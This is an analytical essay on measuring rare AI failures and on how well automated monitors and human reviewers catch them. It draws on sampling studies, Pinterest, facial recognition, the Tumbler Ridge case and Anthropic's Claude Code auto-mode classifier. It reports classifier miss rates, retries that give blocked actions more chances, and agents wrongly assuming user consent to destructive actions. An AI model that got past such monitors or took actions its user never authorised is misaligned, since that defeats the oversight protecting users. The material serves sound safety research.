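A language model can also fail on some attempts at a request and not on others. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, it answered harmfully on 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

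Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers. They altered the model to make harmful answers more likely, by adding to its internal activity a pattern that distinguishes harmful examples from harmless ones. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

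If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples per request, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and relies on an automated judge that sometimes misclassifies answers.

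It also has the same weakness as the example with the dates, because an altered model may rarely produce some of the original's failures. To try to get around this, Reichherzer and colleagues reversed the change that safety training had made to a model. They did this in steps, continuing past the model as it was before safety training, until failures were common. They measured the failure rate there and how steeply it was changing, then extended a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs for each measurement, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of the true rate, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

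The straight-line estimate and the weighted estimate were inaccurate in different cases. On one coding task, the altered model produced none of the failing programs found by direct testing. The weighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3 times the true rate. For a version of the model saved earlier in training, the altered model reproduced most of the failing programs on the same task. The weighted estimate was then 1.3 times the true rate, and the straight-line estimate was five times the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues could explain this pattern only because they had the direct counts. An auditor without them would not know which estimate to trust, although a large gap between the two would at least be a warning.

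Three other papers from July to October 2026 each address a different difficulty. The first is that developers may have no examples of a very rare failure from which to build the altered model. Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights with a training signal that requires no examples. They tested this on artificial events as rare as one in a billion, such as the appearance of particular words. In the tests that were easiest to check, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even when training was counted. The estimates were still rough, and on the smaller of the two models an error by a factor of about 16 was within the normal range.

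The definition of a failure may also change after the test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered. They pause it partway through its answers, copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. They weight the remaining answers to keep the total probability the same. In their main test, this was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. But when they widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the best versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate, while two methods that steer towards the original definition underestimated it by about 60%.

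Finally, people choosing a method for estimating rare failures have to decide which errors matter most. Some methods estimate exactly zero when they find no failures, and common measures of accuracy don't work at zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that can handle zeros and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In tests on very small models, the paper's own method mostly did better when both errors were weighted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. A hospital and a shop could therefore reasonably choose different methods for the same software.

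### Forecasting the riskiest requests

An estimate for one request may be a poor guide to another, even if the two mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another AI reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. One question asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. After launch, a model will receive far more wordings than any test can include.

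*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to predict how risky the worst requests will be. It uses each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to the request shows the unwanted behaviour. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate for a 1-in-1,000 request, and the tenth highest is an estimate for a 1-in-100 request. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to rarer requests.

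The line is straight only after a transformation. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If this continues, the highest probability will be about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, among 10,000 requests and about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60, among 100,000. A test in which the model almost never misbehaved can thus imply that some users will get a bad answer fairly easily.

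To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the results for larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests instead of focusing on the worst.

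For the example service, a factor of ten would be the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 failures a day. The line is based on ten values, so another test set could also produce a quite different forecast. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any answer that their judge would classify as harmful. Their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well.

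Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion daily uses means predicting for a million times as many. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking it would require the enormous test that the method is meant to avoid.

### Measuring live traffic

After launch, an operator can measure how often something goes wrong by sampling real use. Samples taken for audits as a safeguard can also be used for this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. User reports are a poor guide to this share because many people do not report what they see, and some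 were looking for the forbidden content.

Pinterest applies importance sampling to live traffic. Every day, its system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the site's safety software. A language model labels the sampled items, and the system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimated prevalence of violations less precise but does not bias it. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next.

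An 11-fold improvement would help the example service less. A daily sample of 10,000 uses would contain a failure about once every nine days instead of once every 100 days. Even with 100,000 labels a day, the operator would need about three months to collect 100 failures, and the software might have changed several times by then. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that daily estimates of very rare violations have wide margins of error, and suggest larger samples or weekly totals.

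The labeller also makes mistakes. If the operator knows its error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the result:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a labeller marks 0.6% of views as violations, has a false alarm rate of 0.5% and misses 10% of real violations. The true prevalence is then 0.001/0.895, or about 0.11%, less than a fifth of the measured figure. The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is 0.4%, the true prevalence doubles to 0.22%, and if it is 0.6%, there may be no violations at all.

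For the example service, even an excellent labeller with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure. To subtract them accurately, the operator would need to know the false alarm rate to within about 1 in 10 million. By the standard error formula, that would take about 10 billion hand-checked cases, or ten days of the service's entire traffic. Having people recheck every case the labeller marks as a failure takes much less work. This removes the false alarms, apart from the reviewers' own errors, but doesn't find the failures the labeller missed.

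Pinterest mostly leaves the correction out of its published figure and tracks the labeller's error rates separately, by having people check some of the labeller's decisions each day. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes come less from sampling error than from unclear cases and shifts in what people post. Collecting more labels also does not fix errors that occur because the labeller applies a wrong interpretation of the rule.

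### Changed use and undefined failures

These estimates apply to the mix of requests that the developer or operator sampled. Suppose the example service opens in a new country, and the share of requests with an unusual date rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The failure rate rises to 1 in 100,000 and the service fails 10,000 times a day, even though nobody has changed the software. A developer who knows the new share can recalculate the rate, because the test measured failures on unusual dates separately. The developer cannot do this for a kind of request that the test never included. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in use, but they warn that attackers adapt their requests to the model and that users take up new applications as models improve. Live sampling can detect such changes, but only after they have begun to affect people.

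Every method also depends on a person or program that can recognise a failure. None of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy before the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, so a larger sample would not have produced an estimate of it. Operators who store samples can go back and count a new type of failure once somebody has defined it.

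## Picking out the cases that people should see

### Precision

Nobody can read a billion cases a day, so the example service needs software that picks out likely failures for its reviewers. Suppose its detector catches 99% of failures and flags only 0.1% of harmless cases. On an ordinary day it flags 990 of the 1,000 failures, along with about a million harmless cases. If each reviewer checks 200 cases a day, the operator needs about 5,000 reviewers, and each of them will see a real failure about once every five working days.

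The precision of a detector follows from three numbers. The share of all cases that are both harmful and flagged is prevalence × (1 − miss rate). The share that are harmless and flagged is (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) / [prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate]

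The harmful cases here are the service's own failures, so the prevalence is one in a million and the precision is about 0.1%. Lowering the miss rate would hardly help, because even a detector that caught every failure would have a precision of about 0.1% at the same false alarm rate. For half of the flagged cases to be real failures, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, the same as the prevalence.

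OpenAI uses a medical comparison to explain why conversations about suicide or psychosis are hard to count. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test misses 1% of sick people and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy.

### Police facial recognition

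Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. London's police force scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and had 10 false alerts, a false alarm rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, precision was at least about 99%.

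The British Transport Police had almost the same false alarm rate but a precision of zero. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the force scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. One false alert is too few to measure a rate well, but the formula predicts this contrast when very few people on the watchlist walk past the camera. A force that quotes only its false alarm rate therefore leaves out how often its alerts are right.

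A "correct" alert also means only that the person is on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch objects, in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*, that most of the people the London system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Since only 10 alerts were false, most of these people must have been on the list for some other reason. Someone who thinks the purpose is to catch people wanted for arrest would put the precision below 50%. The miss rate can't be calculated from the alerts, because the system produces no alert when it fails to recognise someone on the watchlist.

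Eight of the 10 false alerts in London involved Black people. The police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was half, chance alone would produce eight or more out of 10 about 5% of the time, but if it was a quarter, that would happen about once in 2,400 times.

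An alert does not have to lead to a stop. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers did not stop four of the 10 people and spoke briefly to the other six. Officers can check a handful of false alerts a year this way, but the example service's detector produces a million a day.

### Adding a second filter

The usual remedy is a second filter that checks only the cases the first one flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real failures and 1% of the false alarms.

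| | First filter alone | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 990 | 891 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 8% |
| Reviewers needed | 5,005 | 55 |
| Failures that no reviewer sees | 10 | 109 |

The operator needs about 99% fewer reviewers, but the number of failures that no reviewer sees rises from 10 to 109 a day. Reviewers will also fail to recognize some of the 891 they do see.

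The effect of several filters is easier to work out with odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless cases. Each filter multiplies the odds by the share of harmful cases it keeps divided by the share of harmless cases it keeps. The example service starts at one failure to a million harmless cases. The first filter multiplies these odds by 0.99/0.001 = 990 and the second by 0.90/0.01 = 90, which gives odds of about 0.089 to 1, or a precision of 8%. A third filter that kept 90% of the failures and 8% of the false alarms would bring the odds to about even, but it would discard another 89 failures. Later filters cannot recover failures that earlier ones dropped, so each added filter raises the overall miss rate unless it keeps every failure that reaches it.

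An operator also has to test the second filter on cases that the first filter has flagged. The harmless cases in that group resemble failures, so they are harder to clear than ordinary harmless cases. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless cases may wrongly flag a much larger share of these.

### Anthropic's two-stage check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured results for two filters. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. By default, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026, the company introduced a mode in which software makes most of these decisions.

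Simple rules allow the safest actions. The agent may read and search files without a check because this changes nothing, and it may edit files inside the user's project because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a language model, which first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model examines the same record again and reasons through the case before deciding.

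The filters receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to sway the filters toward a bad decision. When its engineers restored the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the filters did worse on a test set of dangerous actions.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
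| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions let through, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks let through, among 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the dangerous actions that reached it. The 90% assumed for dangerous actions at the example service's second filter is therefore realistic, but the 1% assumed for false alarms looks optimistic.

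The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder for software to detect too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every fix it found made the results worse overall.

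Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what users would otherwise do. Anthropic considers the mode a large improvement for users who had switched off all permission requests, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully. It advises against using the mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

False alarms cause little disruption in this design because a blocked action does not go straight to a person. The agent learns why the filter blocked the action and usually finds another way to do the job. The system calls in a person after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in 16 million sets of three actions, but in practice they will cluster because a stuck agent tends to try similar things.

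Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If an agent kept attempting one, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The agent is instructed to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block, so the real figure depends on how well it follows those instructions.

### Thresholds and the number of reviewers

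Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a case goes to a person. Raising the threshold gives reviewers fewer cases but misses more failures. The table below shows this for the example service's first detector, assuming that the scores of harmless cases and of failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | Failures flagged | Failures missed | Precision | Reviewers needed |
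|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 0.1% | 5,005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 955 | 45 | 0.9% | 505 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 875 | 125 | 8% | 55 |
| 1 in 1 million | 746 | 254 | 43% | 9 |

Moving from the first row to the second saves 4,500 reviewers but misses 35 more failures a day. Moving from the third to the fourth saves only 46 reviewers and misses 129 more failures a day. Real scores rarely follow such smooth curves, especially at the extremes, but each step usually saves fewer reviewers and adds more missed failures than the one before.

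The stricter threshold in the third row does almost as well as the two filters together, which caught 891 failures with the same 55 reviewers. A second filter is therefore worth adding only if it does clearly better than a stricter threshold on the first. This is most likely when the second filter uses information or careful reasoning that would be too expensive to apply to every case. Anthropic used two stages because reasoning through every action would have cost more.

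The number of reviewers often determines the threshold, although in principle an operator would choose it by comparing the harm of a missed failure with the cost of a review. If 55 reviewers can read about 11,000 cases a day, their manager sets the threshold to produce about that many flags. A lower threshold would only build up a queue of unread cases, and if the queue is long, those at the back may wait until the harm is done.

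A threshold set this way can let the miss rate rise without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the example service's traffic doubles while the review team stays the same size. To keep flags at 11,000 a day, the manager has to raise the threshold. On the same bell curves, the miss rate then rises from 12.5% to about 16%, and missed failures rise from 125 to about 325 a day. The reviewers would notice no change in their workload. More of the cases they saw would be real failures, so they might even think the service had got worse and the detector better.

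Correlated failures cause the opposite problem, which is too many flagged cases. On a day with 11,000 failures instead of 1,000, the detector at the third row's threshold would flag almost 20,000 cases, nearly twice what the team can read. Raising the threshold that day would keep the queue short, but more real failures would go unreviewed when there are unusually many of them. The manager would do better to look for the shared cause.

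Whatever threshold the operator chooses, somebody has to check a sample of the unflagged cases to estimate how many failures the detector missed.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Even when a detector picks out the right case, the people who review it may apply their own threshold for acting. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to the Canadian authorities, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

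O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation, which led to the ban. OpenAI required signs of "credible and imminent planning" for a referral, and it concluded that the conversations it could see did not meet that standard.

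The Next Web (2026), drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, points out that the law lets companies decide for themselves whether to report such users.

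The parties dispute who made the decision and why. People who were at the school sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the team responsible for public relations overruled the safety team (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. The government of British Columbia has also sued, and argues that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. No court has tested the province's allegations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

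The detector succeeded by the usual measures, since it flagged a dangerous user and sent the case to people months before the attack. A lower miss rate at that stage would have made no difference. The ban did not end the danger because the user opened a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return did not catch this one, and the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

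OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company found it today. OpenAI had begun work on the new criteria several months before the letter. The letter does not mention re-examining accounts banned under the old criteria, although doing so might have brought this account back to the reviewers' attention.

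O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and that it may pause an account after several such chats.

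OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every 6 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore work out how much the new criteria raised the number of referrals, or how many referrals concerned people who would have hurt someone. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these figures.

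Under looser criteria, the police will almost certainly receive more reports about people who were never going to attack anyone, and a mistaken report can do serious harm. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less information than OpenAI's own reviewers could have had.

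Outsiders have had even less information in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI refused to give the shooter's ChatGPT conversations to the government of British Columbia. It also went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. On 5 December 2026, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations' release. Publishing them would let people outside the company and the courts judge whether the messages fell short of OpenAI's old threshold, though readers who know about the shooting will find the warning signs easier to see than the reviewers did in June 2025.

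## How well people catch rare errors

After both filters, the example service's 55 reviewers receive about 10,900 cases a day, of which 891 are real failures. If the reviewers catch 70% of these, they stop 624. If they catch 13.6%, they stop 121, and the other 770 go through with a person's approval. The filters also keep 109 failures from reaching reviewers, so between 376 and 879 of the day's 1,000 failures would still take effect.

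Researchers slipped 50 cancer cases into the normal workload of an urban hospital's breast screening service over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, 13.6% of software testers stopped a dangerous command.

Psychologists have found several reasons people miss rare errors. Attention fades during a long watch, people become reluctant to report things they seldom see, they defer to machines, and they lose skills they no longer use. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

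### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes his experiments, which he published in 1948. When people watched a simulated radar display known as the Clock Test, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

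Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. When harmless events arrive faster, the decline tends to be steeper and people detect fewer signals overall, even if the share of events that matter stays the same.

Live monitoring resembles Mackworth's task because a supervisor may have to notice a brief change on a dashboard. In exception review, the case stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between fleeting signals and medical images. Mackworth's result is therefore better evidence about a supervisor who overlooks a sudden rise in errors than about a clerk who approves a forged document.

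As a watch goes on, people often report fewer signals without becoming less alert. In many experiments, they could still distinguish signals from other events as well as before, but had become less willing to report one. They may have learned how rarely signals appeared.

### Rare targets

People who are fresh also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets, using data from millions of searches in a game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association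 for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tasks, separates two influences on the miss rate: sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence, but their sensitivity did not clearly change.

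Suppose the example service's reviewers miss 10% of the failures they see and wrongly stop 10% of the harmless cases. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, equally sensitive reviewers with a stricter criterion for stopping a case might miss 30% of failures and wrongly stop about 2% of harmless cases. Each day, they would stop 178 fewer failures and about 790 fewer harmless cases. Some shift of this kind is sensible when failures are rare, because a doubtful case is then more likely to be harmless. But the reviewers are responding to how often failures occur, and may not give enough weight to how much harm each one does.

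The average size of the shift is uncertain. Smaller studies found larger shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. They found no clear difference between novices and professionals. Most of the experiments put targets in 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%.

Immediate feedback made the shift larger, probably because people kept seeing how rare the targets were. Without feedback, the opposite can happen when people sort ambiguous items into categories: as one category becomes rarer, they expand it to include milder examples. A moderator who sees fewer threats, for example, might start to count rude remarks as threats.

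The rare-target effect is another reason for the example service to use a good filter. With the first filter alone, only 0.1% of flagged cases would be failures, within the range where the game's players missed most targets. The second filter raises that share to 8%, but unusual kinds of failure would still be extremely rare in the queue. A kind that makes up 1% of all failures would account for about nine flagged cases a day, so each reviewer would see one about every six working days.

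### Automation bias

Fading attention and rare targets affect people who search without help, while automation bias arises when a machine has already suggested an answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own, which psychologists call anchoring. People also rely on poor signs of quality, such as fluent writing, citations, or a program passing its tests. Experts do this too, especially just outside their specialty, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

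The kind of error that automation bias causes depends on what the machine recommends. A doctor who checks prescriptions that software has recommended renewing may let bad ones through. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases may stop too many harmless ones, because the flag suggests that something is wrong.

An operator cannot detect automation bias by counting how often people agree with the software. The doctors in Utah's pilot agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended, which could mean that the software was good, that the doctors deferred to it, or both. A better test would be to give two similar groups of doctors the same cases in which the software wrongly recommended renewal, show the recommendation to only one group, and compare how many renewals each group approved.

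Making people accountable for their decisions seems to help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

### Loss of skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails and someone has to take over. Rest will not restore a skill that a reviewer has not used for two years, though it may restore a tired reviewer's attention.

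Bainbridge argued that operators would lose their skills, but did not measure how fast this happens. Bodkin and colleagues describe recent evidence about people who are still learning. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not significantly faster on average. Reviewers of AI-written code need these same skills, so some people who learn with AI may never acquire the skills they would need to review it.

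To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If they cannot, development of that piece stops until they can. The audits would check only a sample, but people who knew that an auditor might question them would have a reason to understand all of their work. Bodkin and colleagues base this expectation partly on the 1996 accountability experiment, and have not yet shown that the audits would reduce errors.

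### Anthropic's test with 1,053 software testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people catch a dangerous action by an AI agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Working in a purpose-built environment, they decided whether to approve the agent's requests to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. That command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

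Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check performed equally well throughout.

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. How well the result applies to other reviewers is less certain. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An engineer whose own customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, while real threats may be subtler.

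Other evidence suggests that having something at stake helps but does not solve the problem. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Radiologists have far more at stake than hired testers, and they still missed 30% of the planted cancers. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for experts guarding their own systems, but it would be unwise to assume they catch nearly everything.

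Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester has a one-in-seven chance of noticing. An operator should find and hire the careful people if they exist, but if everyone has the same chance, selective hiring would make no difference and a second reviewer might help. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Testing each person several times would settle both questions, though testers who noticed one planted command would start looking for others.

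The comparison also needs a false alarm rate, because a tester who rejected every request would have caught every dangerous command but blocked every harmless one too. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of harmless requests the testers rejected. In the company's earlier tests, the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most requests are harmless, so this alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different tasks. Another limitation is that an AI model did the grading. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to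 justify a new default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The study does not show why the testers missed the command, which a generally competent machine had proposed after a series of harmless requests. The command's rarity, fading attention and automation bias could all have contributed.

### What people add to an automated check

Gaube and colleagues say the most demanding goal of oversight is synergy, in which people and software together do better than either alone. They warn that overseers can miss errors or fail to intervene effectively, and cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues among their evidence.

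Anthropic's study gives enough detail to calculate how much the testers would have added to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those. If a command could run only when both the check and the tester approved it, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed. If their successes had been unrelated to the software's, a 13.6% catch rate would have produced about 16. These commands were apparently harder for people too, so the testers were least useful when the software failed.

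*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of code changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

Human reviewers do not appear to have kept up with the company's total number of changes, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

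The revert figures don't show whether the AI reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch or people had not been catching many of them before. They are also a crude measure of quality, since a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Because the total number of changes tripled, there are three times as many to undo even if the share that gets reverted stays the same.

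### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers check every flagged case, and the operator stops a case if either objects. If each misses 30% of failures and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of failures. The combined miss rate stays at 30% if they miss exactly the same cases.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, used this reasoning to separate random misses from misses that depend on the case. If people miss a share P₁ of targets in the first search and P₂ in the second, the share missed both times should be P₁ × P₂ when misses are random, and the smaller of P₁ and P₂ when they depend entirely on the case. Most real tasks probably lie in between. The table shows how many of the 891 failures the example service would stop under different assumptions, including that half of each reviewer's misses are failures neither could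 find.

| Reviewers | Each misses 30% | Each catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 624 | 121 |
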